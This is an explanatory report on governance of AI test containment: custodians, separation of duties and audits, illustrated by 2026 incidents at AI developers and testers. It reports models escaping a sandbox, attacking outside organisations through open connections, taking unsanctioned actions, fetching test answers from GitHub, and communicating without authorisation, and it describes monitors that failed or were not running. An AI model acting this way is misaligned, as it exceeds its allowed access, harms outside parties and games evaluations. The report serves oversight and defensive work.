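# Who checks that AI containment still holds: custodians, periodic integrity checks and independent auditors

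## What containment is and why it has to be checked again

Containment, in AI development, is the set of technical and organisational limits meant to keep an AI system from reaching networks, data or tools outside its assigned environment. A boundary is one of these limits, such as "this machine has no route to the internet" or "no password on this machine opens an account elsewhere". AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run models behind boundaries during testing and some of their training, as do the outside testers they work with, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In July and August 2026, all three organisations disclosed that models under test had acted without permission against outside organisations. Even when engineers build a boundary well, they may not know a month later whether it still holds, so someone has to check it again.

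### Why models run in closed environments

Before releasing a model, developers want to know what it can do, including what harm it could cause. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and fetch a hidden piece of text. A released product would block much of this with classifiers, which are programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Leaving the classifiers on would mean testing them as much as the model, so testers weaken them or switch them off. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that such testing is safe only if the containment is adequate.

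Cyber tests also strain containment more than most uses of a model do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives two reasons. The tests favour models that keep probing their surroundings and working around obstacles, and testers repeat them many thousands of times. Repetition makes even rare failures likely to occur. If only one run in ten thousand would find a certain gap, that gap would turn up about fourteen times in 141,006 runs, the number Anthropic went back and reviewed in July.

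The central part of a closed environment is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model's commands run. The model usually runs elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a setup in which a control program outside the sandbox receives the model's requests and sends the commands in. AISI offers sandboxes of different strengths, up to virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) for high-risk tests. It divides isolation into three parts: which tools the model may use, whether the model can break out onto the host computer, and what it can reach over the network.

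The rest of containment consists of network rules, credentials and monitoring. Anthropic now asks partners who run cyber tests on its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to allow no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's API, through which programs send it requests. The API keys, which work like passwords, should stay outside the sandbox. A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a person when a run leaves its scope, and end the run.

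All of this separation is done in software. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls sandboxes "notoriously insecure". Khlaaf used to audit systems like those in nuclear power plants, where engineers often use an air gap, a physical disconnection from the internet that can't be undone by editing a settings file. The engineering of sandboxes is also unfinished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, gives secure evaluation infrastructure its own heading among the research areas.

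### One word for many claims

In a hypothetical company, a six-person cyber-testing team runs models in a test environment called Range 4. The team is the operator, meaning the team or company that runs the AI system inside the contained environment. Range 4's only rule about the outside world is that no machine in it can reach the internet.

When the head of the team tells her director on Monday that Range 4 is contained, she is making several claims. The rule on internet access is in force on every machine, including the two that joined last week. The server that supplies the machines' software passes nothing else along. No password left inside the range gives access to anything outside it. A program in the sandbox cannot take over the computer that runs the sandbox. The monitor is running, and its alerts reach someone on duty. Any of these claims can be false while the rest are true, and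 any that are true on Monday can become false later that week.

This happened in one of AISI's own experiments. AISI blocked all external network access for an AI agent (a model that uses tools and works through many steps on its own), except for relays to the language models it needed. AISI reports that the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name and built up a detailed picture of part of the institute's cloud infrastructure. The restriction limited where the agent could send traffic but not what it could read.

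Most of the ways a containment claim can become false are ordinary. On Wednesday an engineer in Range 4 opens a route to the internet to fetch a missing piece of software, then forgets to close it before going home. Nobody notices, because everything keeps working. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had used various misconfigurations, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden resources. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using AI models to search AISI's own research platform for the same sort of error.

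Shared services are harder to keep track of. Range 4's software server also supplies forty other teams. If the server's administrators change a setting for another team, they may also change Range 4's boundary, even though nobody in Range 4 has changed anything.

A boundary can fail without any change to its settings if a person or model discovers a software flaw that was there from the start. Testing can miss such flaws because it covers only the weaknesses the tester knew to try. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox that its models got past in July, but the models used previously unknown flaws.

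Containment can also weaken when staff leave. If the engineer who knew why Range 4 has no internet access takes another job without recording the reason, her successor may treat the rule as a nuisance.

Containment may also need to be checked again when only the model has changed. AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber tests, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier generations. It did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Similarly, if a boundary was tested in March by having a model attack it, the result is weak evidence that the boundary will hold against October's model.

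### Three events that get confused

Containment can fail because people leave a boundary open by mistake or because a model breaks through a closed one. In the case Anthropic disclosed in July, a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models broke out of an environment in July that gave them no direct internet access.

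A model can also act outside its task through access that testers granted on purpose, without breaking any boundary. In July, AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, giving the agents internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. It found no resulting real-world harm, and no agent broke out of the sandbox. Testing the network settings would not have revealed a problem, because they were set as intended.

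Press and policy accounts tend not to distinguish between models that break out of containment, models that leave through an open path, and models that were given internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reported that both companies had admitted their models "escaped", although Anthropic's models had gone through an open path. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) announced an event on "containment failures" at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. The term fits AISI's case only loosely, because the internet was part of its agents' assigned environment.

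The confusion matters because the remedies differ. A simple connection test before each run would catch the open route in Range 4, but it would probably miss an undiscovered software flaw. Better remedies for such a flaw are stronger isolation, more than one layer of it, and people or models assigned to attack it. Where the testers granted the access themselves, they should re-examine that decision. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access, which was previously the default in these tests.

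Some containment gaps are partly deliberate and partly mistaken. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*, a secondary account written with AI assistance, describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The tester's allowlist (the list of addresses a machine may contact) blocked most of the web but left GitHub, a site for sharing code, reachable for software maintenance. The model fetched the test answers from there. Somebody had granted that access on purpose, but it was broader than they intended. For checking purposes, this counts as a mistake, because anyone who compared the allowlist with what the test required could have found the gap.

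A human mistake does not rule out a problem with the model. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). A month later it named two alignment problems as well as the operational one. Classifying incidents by what happened to the containment boundary shows only what work on that boundary was missing.

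### Checks, monitoring and audits

Marta, who runs the company's laboratory infrastructure, is the custodian of the internet rule in Range 4. A custodian is the named person accountable for a boundary holding and for its checks happening on time, though someone else may carry out the checks. The term comes from fields such as laboratory and nuclear security. AI organisations more often say "owner" or "responsible officer". Anthropic, for example, uses "environment owners", and AISI uses "senior responsible owners". The word "owner" can blur the line between building an environment and checking it. When Anthropic overhauled its training environments in spring 2026, it asked the owners to test and fix environments they had built themselves.

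An integrity check tests whether a boundary still holds and records the evidence. The verifier is the person or body that carries out the check. In Range 4, the verifier is Joel, an engineer from the company's network group. He logs in to each machine, tries to reach an outside address, and files the result with the date. Joel comes from outside the cyber-testing team because of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody both does the work and certifies it.

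Continuous monitoring detects whether something is crossing the boundary, while Joel checks for open routes. If the route in Range 4 is open from Wednesday and no model uses it until the following Tuesday, a company that has only monitoring will detect nothing for six days, though Joel could have found the route on Thursday. But if the company has only Joel's check on Monday morning, it will miss whatever crosses that afternoon.

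Monitoring can also be too general, or not running at all. AISI's agents began acting out of scope on 25 July, but AISI had no monitor built to watch the test as it ran, and its ordinary security monitoring did not detect odd traffic until 28 July. OpenAI had monitors for its models' written reasoning, but they did not run on the evaluations involved in its July incident. Output filters can be missing in the same way, though they are not a containment boundary. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. "The monitor is on" therefore belongs on Joel's list of claims.

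An audit examines whether people are doing the checks and whether the checks work. The auditor must be independent of both the operator and the custodian. Range 4's auditor is Ines, from an outside firm. She would look for failures like one Anthropic found when it reviewed its own training environments. Automated monitors had flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and those environments stayed in use.

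Ines can't rely only on reading Joel's files, because a neat file can still be wrong. She can plant a seeded fault, a harmless defect meant to test whether a check will find it. In Range 4, this might be an open route to a single address that the company controls. She can also order a back-check, which is a second, independent measurement of a sample of what a verifier has already reported on. For example, she might have five of the forty machines that Joel passed measured again.

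The exposure window is the time between a boundary failing and someone finding out. In Range 4 it runs from Wednesday evening until Joel's next check, or until the monitor catches something going through. Real windows can be much longer. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, as the office of US Representative Casar pointed out in a letter to the company. Three months is a minimum, because the window opens when the boundary fails and a model may take some time to find the gap.

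Joel may also be ill on the day a check is due. A lapse rule sets what happens to the work when a check is overdue. Range 4 might shut that evening, or run for another week while someone finds a substitute. Without a rule, it will most likely keep running. After a shutdown, the environment may need recertification, which is a new approval, before anyone can use it again. In the spring, for example, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems that included misconfiguration, and every environment that needed fixing had to be recertified before it could enter another training run.

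## Naming a custodian for each boundary

In Range 4, Marta is responsible for the rule that no machine can reach the internet. Everyone there works for one company, so they can easily find out who she is. When two companies share a test environment, each can assume that the other has someone in that role. That appears to be what went wrong in 2026 at Irregular, a firm that runs cybersecurity tests on unreleased models for developers including Anthropic and OpenAI.

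### Who knew what at Irregular

Irregular built the tests. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but its machines could reach the internet. In seven runs, which Anthropic groups into four incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations.

Anthropic attributed the open internet connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration", and wrote that neither company had known about the connection until July. A written agreement would prevent a misunderstanding in which Irregular leaves the internet on because it thinks Anthropic wants it on. It would not prevent a misconfiguration, where both companies want the internet off but an engineer gets a setting wrong, so somebody also has to test the connection. Anthropic did not explain how the two faults combined, and neither company's account mentions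 anyone whose job was to check whether the connection was open.

Irregular also called the access unintentional in an unsigned post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, but argued that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it. A firm that gives some test environments internet access and closes others off has to know what the customer expects of each one. Irregular now plans to agree with its customers on a clearer process for documenting each test's setup, assumptions and parameters.

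A separate mistake made one of the incidents possible. Irregular's engineers had invented a company for the model to attack, but its name matched a real domain. The firm typically checks for such overlaps, but it missed this one because the domain was little known. Irregular attributed the miss to "human oversight". Closing the connection would have prevented any harm from the name, while a different name would only have made the open connection less dangerous. The name and the connection are separate boundaries, and different people would normally look after them.

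Anthropic learned of the problem before Irregular did. It began searching transcripts on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By Friday it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It told Irregular on Monday 27 July. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. So at least one of Irregular's environments was open in January, about six months before either company knew. Each of the models' runs took between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which would have given a person watching the network plenty of time to step in.

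The stop on 23 July covered only Anthropic's own evaluations. Irregular disabled the affected test after working with a customer on the problem, but neither company gives the date or says whether other customers' models were still running in the test that weekend. If Anthropic had known of a custodian at Irregular, it could have called that person on Thursday night.

Other customers also used Irregular's environments. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the models involved included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes OpenAI's case much as it describes Anthropic's: the instructions ruled out internet access, the environment allowed it, and a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to one issue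 in a single test scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's July account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario.

In a letter of 10 August, US Representative Greg Casar and 21 other members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had verified the integrity of its partner's environment, why Irregular had not detected the incidents, and whether Anthropic had helped to design or review Irregular's logging (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar found the reply insufficient. On 2 September Casar (2026) asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He presented this as a question that Anthropic had already failed to answer, but he had not asked in the August letter who was responsible. Anthropic came closest to an answer in its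 July account, where it conceded that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly but did not say whose task that had been.

Irregular argues in its defence that these tests are hard to monitor, because a model doing a hacking exercise looks suspicious all the time and existing monitors flag most of its legitimate actions. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This is a fair explanation for missing an unusual attack, but a weaker one for missing the open connection. In an environment that is supposed to have no internet access, any traffic to an outside address other than the model's own API is a fault, whatever the model is doing. Someone assigned to look for that traffic would not have needed to understand the attack.

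### From a list to a name

Assigning custodians starts with a list of boundaries, and that list can leave some out. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Among other things, the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. In August, Anthropic admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". One of the incidents at Irregular took place in April, the month the effort began.

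It is safer for a company to list boundaries by starting from its models, because a list made by going through its own systems will tend to leave out a contractor's boundaries. For each unreleased model, the company writes down every place where the model runs, including places that belong to someone else, and then the limits that containment depends on in each place. Every line should be a claim that a person can test, such as "No machine in Range 4 can open a connection to an outside address." The claim "Range 4 is contained" is too vague to assign to anyone.

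Each boundary needs one named custodian and a named deputy. Naming a team isn't enough, because each member can assume a colleague is handling it. The deputy covers nights, holidays and illness, when long automated runs tend to be left unattended. A deputy can't do this without the custodian's passwords or without knowing she has the role, so she should take over from time to time while the custodian is available to answer questions.

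The custodian also needs the authority to stop a run without asking the person who wants its results. At Irregular, customers typically expect results in about 48 to 72 hours, and a round of testing involves thousands of simulations or more. Stopping the work for a day uses up a third to a half of that time. Few junior engineers will do that on a suspicion unless their managers have already told them in writing that they may.

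Restarting a run can require more checks and approval than stopping it. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. One of its ten practices is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume activity. According to a legal summary, National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, companies should also start or resume a run only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk. This fits well with giving a custodian the authority to stop a run. Marta can stop one on her own at two in the morning, and her director decides with her the next day whether it may resume.

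A custodian also needs time and access, which are easy to overlook. Someone who has forty boundaries to look after on top of a full-time job cannot check them properly. A custodian who cannot see the network settings, or has to ask the operator for the logs, will know only what the operator passes on.

### A table for a shared environment

When a developer and a contractor share an environment, they also have to write down who verifies what. Suppose Marta's company hires a contractor to test a new model in the contractor's own environment, Range 7. The developer's team is Marta, Joel and Ruth, who heads cyber-testing. The contractor's team is Tomas and Lena in infrastructure, Priya, who writes the test scenarios, and Owen in security. Before the first run, the two teams fill in this table together.

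| Boundary | Custodian (deputy) | Verifier | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine in Range 7 can reach an outside address, except the model's API | Tomas, contractor (Lena) | Joel, developer | Tries outside addresses from every machine |
| Invented company names lead nowhere outside Range 7 | Priya, contractor (Tomas) | Owen, contractor | Looks up every name again on the day of the run |
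| The developer's API keys stay outside the sandbox | Marta, developer (Ruth) | Owen, contractor | Searches the machines for keys |
| The prompt names the permitted targets and forbids all others | Ruth, developer (Marta) | Tomas, contractor | Compares the prompt with the real network settings |
| Someone watches the network logs during every run and can reach Tomas | Lena, contractor (Tomas) | Joel, developer | Attempts a forbidden connection and waits for the phone to ring |

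If Tomas thinks the developer wants internet access and Ruth thinks there is none, they will discover the mismatch while agreeing on the wording of the table's first row. If they agree and somebody then leaves a route open by mistake, Joel's connection goes through and he rings Tomas. The fourth row deals with an error on the developer's side in the Irregular incidents, where the prompt described a network that didn't exist. Ruth can write a clear prompt and still be wrong, because Tomas can see the contractor's settings and she can't.

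The fifth row provides the answer to Casar's question in advance. If nobody has looked at the logs, both companies know whom to ask, although the row doesn't make the logs any easier to read.

A table like this is reliable only to the extent that the setup Joel tested matches the one in which the model runs. Irregular notes that different experiments often use different parameters, so Joel may learn little about Tuesday's configuration from a pass on Monday's. SC Media's columnist suggests that every evaluation should leave a "receipt", like the records engineers keep when they change live software, showing which version ran, with what configuration, who approved it and what changed. A contractor that discovers a fault three months later can then tell each customer whether its runs used the faulty setup. The columnist thinks contracts should give customers a right to this answer, since most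 cover the scope of one engagement and leave out the infrastructure under it.

If four developers use the contractor's Range 7, each could have its own table, and Tomas should be the custodian of the internet rule in all four. Otherwise Joel might report an open route to one engineer while another keeps running a different developer's model with the route still open. Tomas also has to pass Joel's finding on to the other three customers. Contracts often keep each customer's business secret from the others, so the companies should agree beforehand on what he can tell them.

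Then Tomas takes a job elsewhere. If he leaves without a formal handover, his name stays in the table but the boundary has no custodian. In a formal handover, on a set date, Tomas goes through each of his rows with his successor, explains why the rule exists and which exceptions are open, and lets the successor watch a check. The successor signs, and the contractor tells Marta's company whom to call from now on. If Tomas has to leave before a successor arrives, Lena takes over in her own name. If she has also left, the runs should wait until somebody has signed.

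### What AI developers assign at present

The large AI developers give people and committees responsibility for safety, but mostly for decisions about models. The current, third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees them. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, the company's governance bodies judge whether a model is safe enough to release.

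None of these roles is a custodian for containment. The Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, as a single person with a defined duty, but that duty concerns a company-wide policy. The same person can't reasonably be expected to know whether two machines that joined a test range last week can reach the internet. A committee is even further from the role, because committees suit decisions with a known date, such as a release, and a boundary can open at any time.

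Less has been published about who is responsible at the level of the systems themselves. The "environment owners" at Anthropic and the "senior responsible owners" at AISI are at least individuals or small groups close to the work. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers call for someone to verify the network configuration before every evaluation, but do not require either company to name that person. Irregular has announced a dedicated internal team to challenge its assumptions about security, containment and model control. That team may well find faults in other people's boundaries, but this is a different job from being responsible for one.

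AISI changed its arrangements before resuming work. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that several of the institute's teams, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened control of internet access and added real-time monitoring. They also worked on how the institute makes decisions about risk during an evaluation. These decisions matter here because AISI's agents had used access that staff had granted, so someone had to be accountable for granting it as well as for the settings.

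European rules come closer to requiring companies to assign a custodian. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The results go to the board or an equivalent body. The Code lets the company choose who does the assessment.

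Commitment 8 also separates overseeing a risk from owning it, and calls for ownership at every level from senior executives down to the managers of particular operations. A developer could go further and name an owner for each boundary, though the commitment does not require this. Without that step, a company could assign "cyber risk" to a vice-president and "evaluations" to a manager, document both, and still have nobody responsible for the connection between a contractor's sandbox and the internet.

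In December 2025, when people still saw outside testers mainly as a source of reassurance, Gomez and colleagues listed Irregular's cyber assessments among the external checks that developers commission. They observed that such checks cover narrow technical questions about models and reveal little about how the organisation controls its risks. In January 2026, a Claude model broke into outside systems during one of Irregular's tests.

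### The Responsible Official in a pathogen laboratory

US law is much more specific about laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, such as the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. Any organisation that wants to possess or use them must register and, under section 73.9 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, designate a Responsible Official.

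The government must approve the official a laboratory chooses, after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. The official must be familiar with the rules, have the authority and responsibility to act on the organisation's behalf, and ensure that it complies. The regulation also requires the official to have a physical presence at the site, which a telephone or video link does not satisfy, and to be able to respond in good time when something goes wrong there.

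The official must also ensure that every registered space where the laboratory stores or uses select agents is inspected each year. The laboratory must document the results, correct any deficiencies and document the corrections. Like a custodian, the official does not have to carry out the inspections in person.

The organisation may designate one or more alternates to act when the official is away. An alternate needs the same government approval and the same authority as the official. If the official changes, the laboratory has to amend its registration.

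The parallel with AI testing has limits. An organisation normally has one Responsible Official, who relies on biosafety officers and laboratory heads for the detail. The equivalent in an AI company would be a senior person who oversees the custodians and makes sure that each boundary has one. Yearly inspections are also useful for a laboratory because its walls and air filters change slowly, but they would be of little use for a test range whose settings change every week. The rule's existence doesn't prove that it prevents accidents, but it does mean that a laboratory can tell an inspector who is in charge.

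The treatment of contractors may be the most useful part for AI developers. If one laboratory sends a select agent to another for testing, the receiving laboratory needs its own registration, and therefore its own Responsible Official. Under a similar rule, Irregular would have had to name a person with authority over its environments before Anthropic or OpenAI could send it a model, and the developers would have known who that person was.

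### Blame, and duties that two companies share

Naming one person gives a company someone to blame. An engineer named as custodian of "no internet access" might be blamed for a decision made far above her, such as promising a customer results within 48 hours. If she expects that, she has a reason to keep quiet about near misses, and the company then knows less about its boundaries than before. Some people in the security business would also rely on system design rather than a named person. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Robert Costello, chief digital and information officer at Merlin Group, says he would expect frontier AI companies to set the standard "for designing systems that assume human error". On that view, the way to guard against a forgotten setting is a network that blocks traffic unless someone deliberately opens it.

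Better defaults are worth having, but somebody still has to confirm that they are on. The worry about blame is a good reason to define the custodian's duty narrowly. Tomas is responsible for having the boundary tested on time, reporting the result truthfully and stopping work when the test fails. He is not responsible for every breach. If Joel tested the connection as agreed and a model later gets out through a flaw nobody had discovered, Tomas has done his job.

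Recording refusals also helps. When Tomas asks to postpone a run and his director says no, the director's name and the reason go into the file, and the director answers for that run from then on. If a company won't give Tomas the power to stop work, the objection is sound, and the company should put the director's name in the table from the start.

Anthropic said it was following a "blameless postmortem culture", in which people look for causes rather than culprits, and was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This treats the contractor and Anthropic's own staff decently, and it doesn't conflict with naming custodians, since a company can know who missed something without punishing them. But a company that takes responsibility as a whole still has to tell particular employees what to do.

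The opposite worry is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody takes responsibility for it. An episode at OpenAI seems to bear this out. According to OpenAI's report on its July incident, cited in Casar's September letter, an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The people who could have acted on this did not learn how significant it was. It is less clear whether a custodian would have made the difference, since the team may have misjudged what it saw, and a custodian could have done the same. Still, a team that finds something odd is more likely to report it if it knows who is responsible for dealing with it.

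Shared responsibility for a connection can work if the developer and the contractor each test it as though the other had done nothing, so that it gets tested twice. Problems start when each does a little less because it is counting on the other. Looking back, Anthropic named steps that would have helped, such as carefully validating every path to the internet before the tests began, and wrote that both it and Irregular could have taken such steps. In Range 7, a joint test of the connection should therefore appear as two lines, one with Joel's name and one with Lena's, and neither person should be able to tick off the other's.

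## Keeping the checker independent of the operator

Separation of duties, a practice accountants used long before computers, bars Joel and Lena from ticking off each other's lines. It is awkward to apply because a checker who is independent of the operator may not know the operator's work well enough to know where to look.

### A rule from bookkeeping

When a company buys a machine, somebody has to authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment. A clerk who does all four can order from a company that doesn't exist, record that the goods arrived, and pay for them. If a different person does each step, nobody can commit this fraud without accomplices.

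David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, used a purchase like this one in a 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that most businesses care more about whether their records are accurate. *Commercial Security*, a text on the Cambridge University Computer Laboratory's website, gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the goods. The paper led to a specialist workshop, which Katzke and Ruthberg describe in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. NIST, the US standards agency, holds the workshop volume, which includes the paper and a summary of its rules.

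The rules concern a few kinds of things, each of which has a counterpart in Range 4.

| Clark and Wilson's term | In a company's accounts | In Range 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data item: a record that the rules protect | The ledger | The network rules, the allowlist, the list of machines |
| Transformation procedure: an approved way to change those records | Entering a payment on both sides of the ledger | The script that adds an address to the allowlist |
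| Integrity verification procedure: a test that the records are in a valid state | Balancing the books and counting the stock | Joel's attempts to reach outside addresses from every machine |
| Log: a record that people can add to but not alter | The journal of transactions | The history of who changed what in the range, and when |

The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. The verification procedure confirms that the records are valid at the start. If every approved procedure keeps valid records valid, they stay valid however many changes people make.

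This works fairly well for a ledger, because software can refuse any entry that doesn't come through an approved procedure. It works less well for Range 4. The engineer who opened a route to the internet on Wednesday did it by hand, without an approved script, and the administrators of the shared software server can change the boundary without touching Range 4's own records. Joel has to keep repeating the verification because some changes don't go through an approved procedure.

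Clark and Wilson also require that whoever certifies a procedure not execute it. If one engineer both approves and runs the allowlist script, he can put a version that lets in too many addresses into use before anyone else sees it. Likewise, if Joel writes, runs and certifies the connection test, a flaw in the test can go unnoticed at every weekly check. Someone else, such as Ines, should certify that the test works.

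In the spring, Anthropic gave up the separation between checker and operator by having environment owners check their own work, although the owners also knew those environments best.

Clark and Wilson were guarding against fraud as well as error, while the 2026 containment failures that came from open connections look like honest mistakes. Separation helps with those too, because the engineer who forgot about the open route will probably forget it again when he lists what to test, and Joel isn't relying on the engineer's memory. But two people can share a false belief without conspiring. At Irregular, neither the contractor nor the developer knew that the test environment was online, so having a second company involved didn't help until somebody checked.

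### Who the checker works for

Joel can be outside the cyber-testing team and still share a boss, a deadline and a bonus with its members. The Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), addresses this by sorting people by what they do and whom they report to. Operating teams provide the product and manage its risks. Risk and compliance staff help them, but also monitor and challenge them. Internal audit is independent of management, examines the work of both groups, and reports to the board.

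*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) explains how an AI company could adopt the model, which was already common elsewhere. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no public evidence that the big technology companies or the AI laboratories used it, although the technology companies did have internal audit teams.

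In Range 4, Ruth's testers and Marta both belong to the operating line. Marta is the custodian, but she also has to keep the infrastructure available, so she is managing a risk of her own.

Joel is harder to classify as an operator or a checker because his network group builds and repairs networks, which is operating work. If he set up Range 4's firewall, he is checking his own work. Schuett classifies legal teams by their role in decision-making: lawyers who only support the operating teams count as second line, while those who are themselves responsible for compliance count as first. By a similar test, Joel belongs with the operators if he can change Range 4's settings. The company can keep him as verifier by letting him read and test the settings but not edit them.

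Ines is an external assurance provider under the IIA's scheme because she works for an outside firm. If the company's internal audit team hires her, she follows its plan, and her findings reach the board through the head of that team.

The board then receives two separate reports. The chief risk officer might report that all forty machines passed the connection test in September, and the head of internal audit might add that the test tries to connect to only one outside address. The directors need the second report to judge how much to trust the result.

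It is unclear whether the model reduces risk. Schuett found no high-quality study that tested this, only some evidence for internal audit on its own. In one survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units without an audit. This is weak evidence, because an audit may reassure managers without reducing risk.

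Critics who studied banks found that risk staff were often too close to the people making the profits, and sometimes lacked the skill to challenge them. An AI company could easily repeat the second mistake by choosing a verifier from its compliance staff who understands policies but can't read firewall rules.

### Internal audit at AI developers

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI laboratories should add internal audit, which they seemed to lack. He means a team with its own reporting line to the board, usually through the board's audit committee, so a review doesn't qualify merely because it takes place inside the company.

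His main argument is that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. When he wrote, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safeguards fell short. Since a pause would be extremely costly, the people involved had a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. An internal auditor could sit in on their meetings, interview them and read the documents, then tell the board whether the company was following its framework in substance or only meeting its formal requirements.

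The same incentive affects containment on a smaller scale. If Ruth's team has promised results by Friday, nobody on the team wants to learn on Thursday that the range is open.

Schuett also proposes internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, because it is independent of management but still inside the company, where confidential material is easier to handle. This would have given the OpenAI staff who noticed the models' unauthorised communication in May another way to reach the board, though it would have helped only if they had thought the matter worth reporting.

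From public information, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit team. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, was a partial exception, because his 2022 article listed it among the technology companies with internal audit. He thought those companies' audit teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society.

He concedes that internal audit has three limits. It takes up senior researchers' time, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. Senior managers can find informal ways to influence a team that is formally independent. Its value also depends on its staff, few of whom know both auditing and AI. He proposes using outside auditors alongside the internal team to counter managers' influence, and training auditors in AI and AI staff in auditing to close the skills gap.

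The shortage of skills should matter less for containment than for most of what Schuett wants audited. Judging whether a model is hiding its abilities takes rare expertise, but IT auditors have routinely checked access controls and network logs for decades. Gomez and colleagues make a similar point in their December 2025 paper on how to set up such a team. They divide what the team could audit into three levels: models, the systems around them, and the company's decision-making. Audits of systems cost less than audits of models, draw on established methods, and go out of date more slowly.

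Most boundaries should be set at the system level, but an audit that examines only systems will miss some failures. At AISI the mistake was the decision to allow internet access, so an auditor would have had to examine how the institute made that decision. An audit that examines only decisions can also miss failures. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had documented its risks and incident-handling procedures but had left a known software flaw unpatched.

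They put a chief audit executive in charge, and that executive proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. Whoever writes the plan can leave out an awkward subject. If the head of research wrote it, Range 4 might never be audited.

The auditor also needs access to information, which Gomez and colleagues sort into four kinds. In Range 4, these would be the organisation chart; Joel's written procedure; interviews and incident records; and the logs and settings. With the first two, Ines can judge whether the check is well designed. She needs the other two to find out whether Joel carried it out and whether the range behaves as he reported. If the company withholds them, she should state that she can give only limited assurance.

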